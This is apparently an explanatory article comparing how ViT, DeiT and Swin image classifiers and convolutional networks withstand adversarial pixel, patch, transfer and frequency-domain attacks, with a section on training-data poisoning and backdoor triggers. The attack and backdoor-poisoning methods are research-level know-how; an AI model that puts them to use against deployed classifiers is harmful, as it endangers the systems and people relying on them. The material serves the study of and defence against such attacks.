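# Vision transformers under adversarial and poisoning attacks: how ViT, DeiT and Swin differ from convolutional networks

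## How ViT, DeiT and Swin read an image, and how classifiers are attacked

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, turning each square into a list of numbers, and combining information across the lists with an operation called self-attention. Researchers at Google introduced the standard design, the Vision Transformer or ViT, in October 2020. Until then, convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over neighbouring pixels, had dominated image recognition for most of a decade. Within six months, two well-known variants of ViT appeared: DeiT, from Facebook AI, which kept the architecture but changed how the model learns, and Swin, from Microsoft Research Asia, which changed the architecture.

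An attacker can alter the images given to any of these models after training, often too slightly for a person to notice, or alter the training data to corrupt the model before anyone uses it. It is hard to tell whether transformers withstand attacks better than CNNs, because a ViT and a CNN from a public library usually differ in training data, augmentation and size as well as architecture. Attacks also differ in what they allow the attacker to do and how thoroughly they search.

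### Convolution

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size in this field. It has 50,176 pixels with three values each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer computes each of its outputs from a small neighbourhood. For a single colour channel and a filter of 3 by 3 weights $w$, the output at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$y_{i,j} = \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1} w_{a,b}\, x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

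Training sets the nine weights, and the layer uses the same nine at every position. Each output depends only on nearby inputs (locality), and if an object moves to the right, the filter's response moves to the right with it (translation equivariance). A real layer has many such filters, each summing over all the channels of the layer below.

Each feature in a CNN depends on a larger area of the image as the network gets deeper. Two stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters cover 5 by 5 pixels, and three cover 7 by 7. CNNs also shrink the grid between stages, which makes this area grow faster. ResNet, the CNN family used in most comparisons with transformers, ends with a 7 by 7 grid of features for a 224 by 224 pixel image. A changed pixel therefore affects only nearby features until the later layers spread its effect more widely.

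### ViT: 196 squares and global attention

The transformer was first designed for machine translation and then became the dominant design in language processing. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called input patches. A 224 by 224 image gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total, each with 256 of the image's 50,176 pixels. Some attacks overwrite exactly one input patch, which is about 0.5% of the image.

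The model writes out the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values of an input patch as one vector $x_i$ and multiplies it by a learned matrix $E$. This is the linear embedding, and its result is the token for that patch. (Tokens in the common ViT-Base model also have 768 entries, but nothing requires the two numbers to agree; ViT-Large uses 1,024.) In front of the 196 tokens the model places a class token, a learned vector that has no image content at the start and whose final state decides the classification. It then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens:

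$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Attention treats its tokens as an unordered collection, so without $E_{\text{pos}}$ the model would have no information about where each patch came from. Even with $E_{\text{pos}}$, the model has to learn the two-dimensional layout from data, including the fact that patch 15 is directly below patch 1.

Self-attention then mixes the tokens. Three learned linear maps turn each token $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ is

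$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of a query, 64 in ViT-Base. The output for token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one.

Besides its range, attention differs from convolution in that its weights depend on the image. A CNN's filter weights are fixed after training, but attention weights are computed from the image, so an attacker who controls part of the image also has some control over the weights. The exponential in the softmax also lets one high-scoring token take most of the weight, which attacks on a single input patch can exploit. If 196 tokens have a scaled score of 0 and one has a score of 8, then, since $e^8$ is about 2,981, that one token takes 2,981/(2,981 + 196), or roughly 94%, of the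 weight.

ViT-Base runs twelve such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own maps. It joins their results, then passes each token separately through a small two-layer network. Both steps add their output to their input, so a token keeps its earlier content unless the layer changes it. The model repeats this block twelve times, and a classifier then uses the final class token to compute a score for every class. ViT-Base has 86 million parameters in 12 layers, ViT-Large has 307 million in 24, and ViT-Huge has 632 million in 32. In a name such as ViT-B/16, "B" stands for Base and "16" is the side length of each input patch in pixels.

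Any two squares can thus exchange information in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, in trained models, some heads in the lowest layers attended across most of the image, while others attended mainly to nearby squares.

Because ViT has so little built-in knowledge about images, it needs a lot of training data. The Google team pre-trained its models on 14 million images (ImageNet-21k) or 303 million (the in-house JFT set) before fine-tuning them on ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Many public ViT models have had such pre-training, so comparing one with a CNN trained only on ImageNet changes both the data and the architecture. Resolution can differ as well. Fine-tuning often uses images of 384 by 384 pixels, while the patches stay at 16 by 16, so each image has 576 patches and each patch covers only 0.17% of it.

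The same paper describes hybrids, in which a ResNet processes the image first and the transformer takes its tokens from the ResNet's features. Some robustness comparisons include hybrids as an intermediate case between convolutional networks and pure transformers.

### DeiT: a training recipe, and sometimes a teacher

In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the ViT architecture but trained it on ImageNet with no external data. They introduced a training recipe, which every DeiT model uses, and a method of learning from a CNN, which only the distilled DeiT models use. The two are easy to confuse, but they have to be considered separately when assessing robustness.

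The recipe makes up for missing images with altered copies of the ones available. Compared with the settings that the Google team used for ViT-Base on ImageNet alone, it looks like this:

| Setting | ViT-B on ImageNet only | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 300 | 300 |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Weight decay | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | 0.1 | none |
| Label smoothing | none | 0.1 |
| Stochastic depth | none | 0.1 |
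| Repeated augmentation | no | yes |
| RandAugment | no | yes |
| Mixup (probability) | none | 0.8 |
| CutMix (probability) | none | 1.0 |
| Random erasing (probability) | none | 0.25 |

RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and colour shifts. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by area, while random erasing overwrites a rectangle. Repeated augmentation feeds the model several altered versions of each image, three for DeiT. Stochastic depth skips layers at random. A CNN can be trained with the same methods, which allows a fair test of the architecture. How these methods affect robustness is a separate question.

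DeiT comes in three sizes, all with twelve layers: DeiT-Ti with 5 million parameters, DeiT-S with 22 million and DeiT-B with 86 million. DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B. Touvron and colleagues present DeiT-Ti as the counterpart of ResNet-18 and DeiT-S as the counterpart of ResNet-50, and these pairings recur in later comparisons.

Distillation means training one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeiT's default teacher is RegNetY-16GF, a CNN with 84 million parameters that went through the same data and the same augmentation. For each training image the teacher produces class scores $Z_t$, and the method keeps only the top class, $y_t = \arg\max_c Z_t(c)$. With $Z_s$ for the student's scores, $\psi$ for the softmax, $y$ for the true label and $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ for the cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label),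 the hard-distillation loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\psi(Z_s),\, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\psi(Z_s),\, y_t)$$

In hard distillation, the teacher's predicted label counts as much as the true label. This makes sense because the teacher labels the altered image. If a random crop of a landscape cuts out the small cat in the corner, the official label is still "cat", but the teacher can respond to what the crop shows. Soft distillation, the older method, trains the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, and it needs a temperature and a balancing weight that hard distillation doesn't.

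The distilled models add a distillation token next to the class token, which brings the total to 198. It passes through the same attention layers and has its own classifier at the end. The class token's scores $Z_{\text{cls}}$ answer to the true label and the distillation token's scores $Z_{\text{dist}}$ to the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\psi(Z_{\text{cls}}),\, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\psi(Z_{\text{dist}}),\, y_t)$$

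At test time the model adds the two softmax outputs and picks the class with the highest sum, without using the teacher. An attack on a distilled DeiT therefore targets a transformer with no convolutional layers, whatever the model may have learned from the CNN in training.

### Swin: windows that move and merge

ViT computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens and soon becomes impractical for large images split into small patches. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) restricts attention to small windows, which lets it start from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each with 48 colour values. A 224 by 224 image then yields 56 × 56 = 3,136 tokens. Global attention over these would require about 9.8 million weights per head. Swin divides the grid into 64 windows of 7 by 7 tokens, and each token attends only to the 49 tokens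 in its own window, which reduces the number of weights per head to 153,664.

If the windows were fixed, attention could not pass information between the image's 64 windows. Swin therefore shifts the windows by three tokens (half the window width of seven, rounded down) along both axes in every second layer, so that tokens on either side of an old border share a window. The shift leaves partial windows at the edges of the image. The implementation wraps the grid around to fill them and masks out attention between tokens from parts of the image that are not adjacent.

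Between stages a merging layer joins each group of 2 by 2 neighbouring tokens into one, with twice as many entries as before. The grid halves in height and width while the window stays at 7 by 7 tokens, so each window covers more of the picture:

| Stage | Token grid | Side of one token's square | Windows | Side of one window | Layers in Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 4 pixels | 64 | 28 pixels | 2 |
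| 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 pixels | 16 | 56 pixels | 2 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | 4 | 112 pixels | 6 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 32 pixels | 1 | 224 pixels | 2 |

Swin-T is the smallest version. The larger ones, Swin-S, Swin-B and Swin-L, have 18 layers in stage 3 and otherwise differ only in width.

In the first layer of Swin's stage 1, a token affects at most its own window of 7 by 7 tokens. The shifted windows of the next layer overlap that window and extend the token's reach to at most 14 by 14 tokens. By the end of stage 1, a 4 by 4 pixel square can therefore influence an area of at most 56 by 56 pixels, one sixteenth of the image, whereas in ViT it can influence the whole image after a single layer. In stage 3, three layers are enough to relay information from one corner to the opposite one, and in stage 4 a single window covers the whole image. The reach of Swin's attention grows from local to global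 with depth, much like that of a CNN, although the attention weights inside each window are still computed from the image.

Swin also handles position differently. It adds a learned bias $B$ to the scores inside the softmax:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d} + B\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of one window. The bias depends only on the offset between two tokens, so a table of 13 by 13 values per head covers every offset. Two tokens side by side get the same bias wherever they are, which restores some of the regularity of a CNN. Swin has no class token either, and classifies the average of the 49 tokens in the last stage. Its training on ImageNet follows most of DeiT's recipe, but without repeated augmentation or a teacher.

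### Attacks on a finished model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out a general taxonomy of attacks and defences. Comparisons between transformers and CNNs use a few of these attacks and defences.

The most common threat model lets the attacker change every pixel, but only a little. With $x$ for the image, $y$ for its label, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $L$ for its loss, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

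$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The constraint under the maximum keeps every colour value of every pixel within ε of its original. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 4/255 allows each value to change by up to four of the 255 brightness steps. An altered image that makes the model err is called an adversarial example. The attacker usually has full access to the model, including its weights and gradients, which is called the white-box setting.

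The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

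The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss. The attack moves each value by the step size α in the direction that increases it, and the projection Π brings any value that has left the permitted range back into it. The attack repeats these steps, commonly having started from a random point within the radius.

PGD can fail to find adversarial examples even when a model is not robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, identify the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as causes. When a model gives its chosen class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to zero. The attack then stalls, even if adversarial examples are close by. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large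 constant has this effect without changing its decisions. To avoid this, Croce and Hein introduced a loss that divides one difference of scores by another, so the constant cancels out.

Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the new loss and targets nine wrong classes in turn. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench scores defences with AutoAttack and covered more than 120 of them by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*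 (2022).

The same mathematics yields a defence. Adversarial training puts the attacker's maximisation inside the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The trainer runs PGD on every batch against the current weights, then updates the model on the resulting images instead of the clean ones. Ten PGD steps add ten passes through the network to each update, so the method takes much more compute than ordinary training. The resulting model is also fitted to one kind of change and one radius.

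An adversarial patch reverses the terms of the bounded attack: the attacker may do anything to a small region and nothing to the rest. With a mask $m$ that equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p$$

where $p$ holds the new pixels and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The word "patch" does double duty in this field. An adversarial patch is a region that somebody has repainted, an input patch is one square of the transformer's grid, and the two need not coincide. Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made patches that work in any scene and can be printed out. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the procedure through an operator $A(p, x, t, l)$, which places the patch $p$ on image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$ such as a rotation. The attacker optimises $p$ over many images, places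 and transformations at once. Comparisons of architectures can use a stronger and less practical attack, as Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) do in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*: they fix the position, fill it with noise and optimise the pixels by gradient ascent for each image separately.

White-box access is a generous assumption. In a transfer attack the attacker computes the adversarial example on a source model of their own and submits it to a target model they cannot inspect:

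$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{source}}(x+\delta,\, y), \qquad \text{success if } f_{\text{target}}(x+\delta^{*}) \ne y$$

Here $f_{\text{target}}$ is the class that the target model chooses. The attack's success depends on both models, so a low success rate may reflect a robust target or a poor choice of source. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) also uses transfer to check white-box results. If adversarial images made using another model fool the target more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack was probably limited by uninformative gradients.

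### Attacks on the training data

Poisoning takes place before the model exists. In a backdoor attack the attacker picks a trigger, such as a small pattern in a corner, and a target class $t$. For a chosen share of the training images, the poisoning rate, the attacker inserts the trigger and changes the label:

$$(x,\, y) \;\rightarrow\; (T(x),\, t)$$

where $T(x)$ is the image with the trigger in it. The model learns from the mixture in the ordinary way. If the attack works, it classifies clean images correctly and assigns triggered ones to $t$, and a user who tests it on clean images notices nothing. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the danger for customers who leave training to an outside company. One of their examples is a street-sign classifier that takes a stop sign with a special sticker on it for a speed limit.

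The attacker in that scenario runs the entire training process, as *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (2022) points out. An attacker who can only add images to a dataset that others will use has much less power, because the victim chooses the architecture, the augmentation and the length of training. Triggers also vary in how easy they are to detect. People and algorithms can easily spot the BadNets patterns, while *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) lists WaNet among the later attacks whose triggers people don't notice.

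Poisoning without a trigger aims at the model's behaviour on ordinary, unaltered test images. The attacker may want to lower accuracy across the board or to have one particular image misclassified. In general form, the attacker chooses poisoned data $D_p$ to go with the clean data $D$ so that

$$\max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\, D \cup D_p)$$

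$L_{\text{attack}}$ is high when the trained model does what the attacker wants. The inner minimisation is the difficult part, because the attacker would have to train a model on a set of poisoned images to know exactly what effect they have. Practical methods therefore rely on approximations, often with a stand-in model. An attack tuned on a CNN may then be used against a transformer, or the reverse, so poisoning attacks too may need to transfer between architectures.

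### Counting successes

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it means little unless the attack and radius are reported with it. It is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Certified methods give a lower limit instead. The one Shao and colleagues use has the model classify many copies of an image, each with random noise added. It then uses how consistently the model predicts one class to compute a radius within which the prediction holds with high probability.

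The fooling rate is $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of images the model classifies correctly before the attack and $Q$ is the number of those it misclassifies afterwards. A model with 80% clean accuracy and a fooling rate of 25% has a robust accuracy of 60%. This conversion works only if $P$ includes every image the model classified correctly. Studies that compare two models often use only the images that both classify correctly, so that both are tested on the same images, but robust accuracy can't then be calculated from the fooling rate.

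The attack success rate of a backdoor is the share of images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. A careful count excludes images that already belong to that class, since the model would assign them to it without the trigger. The rate should be reported with accuracy on clean images, because a model that assigned every image to the target class would score 100%, but its low clean accuracy would make the fault obvious.

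## Public models under very small pixel changes

The early comparisons of transformers with CNNs used models that anyone could download. Shao and colleagues, whose preprint dates from 2021 and whose final version dates from 2022, took ImageNet checkpoints from public libraries and attacked them with PGD and AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. They left each model as its designers had trained it, because a single recipe for all of them might have favoured some architectures. The price of this choice is that the models differ in much more than architecture. These are some of the AutoAttack results, with accuracy in per cent and the radius at the head of each column:

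| Model | Pre-training images | Clean | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 14 million | 77.6 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 million | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 14 million | 79.2 | 46.6 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware | none | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| ConvNeXt-S | none | 82.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | none | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
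| ResNet50-swsl | 940 million | 81.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At radius 0.001, ViT-S/16 classified nearly half of the images correctly, compared with 13.2% for ResNet50-32x4d and 15.9% for ConvNeXt-S. ConvNeXt-S is a CNN from 2022 that borrows features of transformers, such as a first layer that cuts the image into squares. With 1,000 images, chance can move each figure by about three points, which is too little to explain the gap. PGD alone would have made ConvNeXt-S look closer to ViT-S/16, since their accuracies under 40 PGD steps at the same radius were 42.4% and 55.4%.

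More pre-training data does not seem to explain the lead. ResNet50-swsl was trained on far more images than any of the ViTs and did worse than the ResNet trained on ImageNet alone. Size doesn't explain it either. This ViT-S/16 has 49 million parameters, about twice as many as the ResNets, but ViT-B/16 has 87 million and was easier to fool.

Training has a large effect. The sharpness-aware model in the table has the same architecture as ViT-B/16, but was trained to find weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. It kept 59.8% at radius 0.001, while DeiT-B without a teacher, which also has this architecture, kept 20.4%. That 39-point gap is larger than the 27-point gap between ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d. Swin-S, also a transformer, kept 7.9%. Among these public checkpoints, the standard ViTs were harder to fool at this radius, but it is unclear how much of that is due to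 attention.

### A quarter of a brightness step

8-bit image files store colour values in whole steps of about 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step, 0.003 is three quarters, 0.005 is one and a quarter, and 0.01 is two and a half. At 0.001 and 0.003, the original is the only 8-bit image within the radius. If the attacker saves an adversarial example of radius 0.001 as an 8-bit file, every change rounds to zero and the saved image is identical to the original.

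Researchers knew that rounding pixel values to whole steps could weaken an attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the widely used Carlini–Wagner attack, which treats pixels as continuous numbers, rounds them at the end, and repairs any damage by changing one pixel value at a time. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) notes that attacks had become so subtle that rounding affected them considerably. Fractional changes are possible if an attacker can feed numbers directly into the model or submit a larger picture that the system shrinks, since shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. Most attackers who upload a picture of the right size can change pixel values only in whole steps.

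At 0.005, the smallest tested radius that allows a whole step, the three standard ViTs kept between 0.5% and 1.0%, and the CNNs kept nothing. The ViTs' lead at 0.001 thus shows that their decision boundaries lie somewhat farther from typical images than the CNNs' do, but it offers almost no protection. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes how the public ImageNet leaderboard ranks adversarially trained models at 4/255, nearly sixteen times the radius at which the ViTs looked strong.

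Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, using radii measured in fractions of a pixel-value step. With 20 iterations of PGD at 0.3 of a step, the attack succeeded on 63.6% of images against ViT-B/16 and 86.3% against ResNet-50. At one full step, the rates were 97.5% and 99.5%. Against a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone, the rate at 0.3 of a step was 68.3%, so the lead over ResNet-50 did not depend on the larger dataset. Benz and colleagues caution that it is nearly impossible to rule out every other factor when using public models.

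In one reported reversal, pixel changes of a tenth of a step succeeded more often against some transformers than against CNNs. Most of this difference arises because the reported success rate includes images that the model got wrong before the attack. The attack raised the error rate of ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone from 20.8% to 44.9%, and that of ResNet-50 from 7.0% to 35.8%. The fooling rates, which count only images the model classified correctly before the attack, are nearly equal, at about 30% for ViT-L/16 and 31% for ResNet-50.

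The models rank differently under other attacks. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) used 1,000 images that all its models classified correctly, which avoids the counting problem. Under PGD with a radius of one step, ViT-S/16 was the hardest to fool, but ResNet-50 matched ViT-L/16 and did better than ViT-B/16. However, this PGD was weak because it ran for ten iterations of a tenth of the radius each, so a pixel reached the limit only if it moved in the same direction every time. When the limit applied to the total squared change across the image instead of the change to each pixel, hybrids of transformers and local modules did best under PGD, while standard ViTs did better under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

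Shao and colleagues also tried an attack that bends the image slightly without changing its colours. ViT-S/16 kept 12.4% accuracy, ResNet18 11.8% and VGG16, an older CNN, 10.8%. They interpret this as consistent with their other results, but the differences are too small to support a firm ranking.

### Certificates

For their certificates, Shao and colleagues used denoised randomized smoothing, in which a denoising network cleans the noisy copies of an image before the finished classifier votes on them. If the winning class takes a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_B$, then with high probability no change smaller than

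$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, 0.25 in these tests, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Shares of 90% and 10% give a radius of about 0.32.

This radius is a Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier table. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by 0.001 gives a length of 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.39. A certificate of 0.4 therefore covers every change an attacker could make at a per-pixel radius of 0.001.

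At a certified radius of 0.4, ViT-S/16 had an accuracy of 44.2%, ConvNeXt-S 39.2% and ResNet50 31.4%. ViT-S/16 led ConvNeXt-S by 5 points, compared with 32 points under AutoAttack. The classifiers differ from those tested under AutoAttack because each now includes a denoiser and a vote.

The denoiser also complicates the comparison with ResNet50. Shao and colleagues found it harder to train a denoiser for the ResNet. On noisy images with no attack, ViT-S/16 reached 64.8% accuracy with its denoiser and ResNet50 only 47.8%. This 17-point gap is larger than the 13-point gap between their certified accuracies at 0.4. Without a denoiser, the two models reached only 5.0% and 6.0% on noisy images. The ViT's higher certified accuracy may therefore come more from how well it worked with its denoiser than from any robustness of its own.

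### The frequency explanation

Shao and colleagues explain the ViTs' greater robustness through spatial frequency. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies represent broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies represent fine lines and grain. The researchers argue that ViTs learn fewer fine patterns than CNNs do that happen to correlate with the labels but mean little, and that tiny changes can disrupt such patterns.

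To test this, they ran PGD in the usual way, took the resulting perturbation apart into waves, and put back only some of them:

$$x_{\text{freq}} = x_0 + \text{IDCT}\big(M_f \odot \text{DCT}(x_{\text{PGD}} - x_0)\big)$$

The mask $M_f$ selects the waves, and IDCT turns them back into pixels. The low-pass mask keeps a block of 32 by 32 coefficients out of 224 by 224, and the high-pass mask keeps 192 by 192 at the other end. At radius 0.01 the models kept these accuracies, in per cent:

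| Model | Clean | Low-pass | High-pass | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 59.8 | 40.4 | 1.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 75.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |

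The fine-grained part of the perturbation alone made the ResNet misclassify nearly every image, while ViT-B/16 still classified a third of them correctly. This advantage disappears in the low-pass column, where the coarse part alone lowered ViT-L/16's accuracy by 29 points and ConvNeXt-S's by 6.

Three of the models add a stage before the transformer layers. The hybrid ViT-B/16-Res takes its tokens from a ResNet, while T2T-ViT-14 and T2T-ViT-24 repeatedly merge neighbouring tokens to capture local structure. All three have higher clean accuracy than the standard ViTs and respond to the high band much as a CNN does. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, ViT-B/16-Res kept 27.7% accuracy, against 39.8% for ViT-B/16. This comparison is the most informative because both models have 87 million parameters and the same pre-training dataset. T2T-ViT-14 fell to 12.9%, but it is smaller and had no pre-training,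 so the merging may not account for the whole drop. T2T-ViT-24, which has ten more transformer layers, kept 20.8%.

The filter test is limited because PGD computes the attack using all frequencies, and the filter removes some of them only afterwards. If the best attack on a ViT relies mainly on lower frequencies, high-pass filtering leaves only the part that contributed little to the attack. An attacker who optimised within the high band from the start might do considerably more damage. The low-pass mask also keeps only 2% of the coefficients while the high-pass mask keeps 73%, so it is fair to compare models within a column, but not one column with the other.

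There is also a theoretical argument for this. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average, and averaging smooths out differences. *Beyond Compression* (2026) summarises earlier work arguing that ViTs therefore weaken high frequencies further with each layer. But this smoothing happens between tokens, and each token represents a square 16 pixels wide. The high-pass band in Shao and colleagues' test contains waves at most 14 pixels long, which fit inside a single square and enter the model through its linear embedding. Averaging over tokens can't by itself explain why ViTs withstand those waves.

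Later work does support the description of where attacks on each architecture concentrate. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked ViT-B/16, Swin-B, DeiT-B and several CNNs on small-image datasets at the much larger radius of 8/255. They then blurred the adversarial and clean images equally, at several levels of blur, and compared the models' accuracy on the two sets. When only the lowest frequencies were left, CNNs were almost as accurate on adversarial images as on clean ones, while transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate. The part of the attack that fools transformers therefore extends into low and middle frequencies.

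Benz and colleagues filtered clean images and likewise found that CNNs lost accuracy faster than ViTs when fine detail was removed, while ViTs lost it faster when coarse structure was removed. Aldahdooh and colleagues, however, found that perturbations against ResNet-50 were concentrated at low frequencies, while those against ViTs were spread over the whole spectrum. They concluded that a wide spread makes a model robust because the attacker has to alter more frequencies. Their conclusion contradicts the other accounts, but it is based on where the perturbation's energy lies, not on which part of the perturbation changes the prediction.

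The best available experiment on whether relying on low frequencies makes a model robust concerns CNNs. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied CNNs trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them harder to fool. Among these models, robustness rose with reliance on low frequencies (a rank correlation of 0.87) and fell with reliance on high ones (−0.81). The researchers then produced the low-frequency preference directly, by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. The preference shifted much further than in the brain-guided models, but robustness improved only modestly. Frequency preference was therefore probably a by-product in the brain-guided models. The same could be true of ViTs, but correlations between public checkpoints can't show whether it is.

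Benz and colleagues propose a different cause, which is that a CNN responds to a pattern wherever it occurs, so an attacker can combine small contributions from every position. They trained a small CNN, a fully connected network and a ViT to distinguish two images, one with a vertical stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the CNN with the smallest change, which had a Euclidean length of 12.6, compared with 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the ViT. The perturbation for the CNN consisted of stripes all over the image. The experiment used only two training images, and Benz and colleagues call the link vague.

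### Attacking phase and magnitude

If ordinary attacks mostly add fine grain, they may simply suit CNNs. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, looked for attacks that suit transformers. The Fourier transform describes an image by a magnitude $M$ and a phase $\phi$ for each frequency: how strong the wave is, and where its crests lie. Their phase attack shifts the crests,

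$$X' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\{M e^{i(\phi + \delta)}\}$$

and chooses the shifts δ to minimise $\lambda \|X' - X\|_2 - \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f(X'), y)$. The first term keeps the image close to the original, the second raises the classifier's loss, and λ sets the balance. A magnitude attack multiplies $M$ instead, and a pixel attack adds changes to the pixels as usual.

The three attacks have no common radius, so Kim and colleagues compared them at equal image quality, measured mainly by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher values mean smaller changes. The pixel attack was the strongest against ResNet50 and ResNet152, while the phase attack was the strongest against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. In the range where attacks often succeed, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets under the pixel attack but less robust under the other two.

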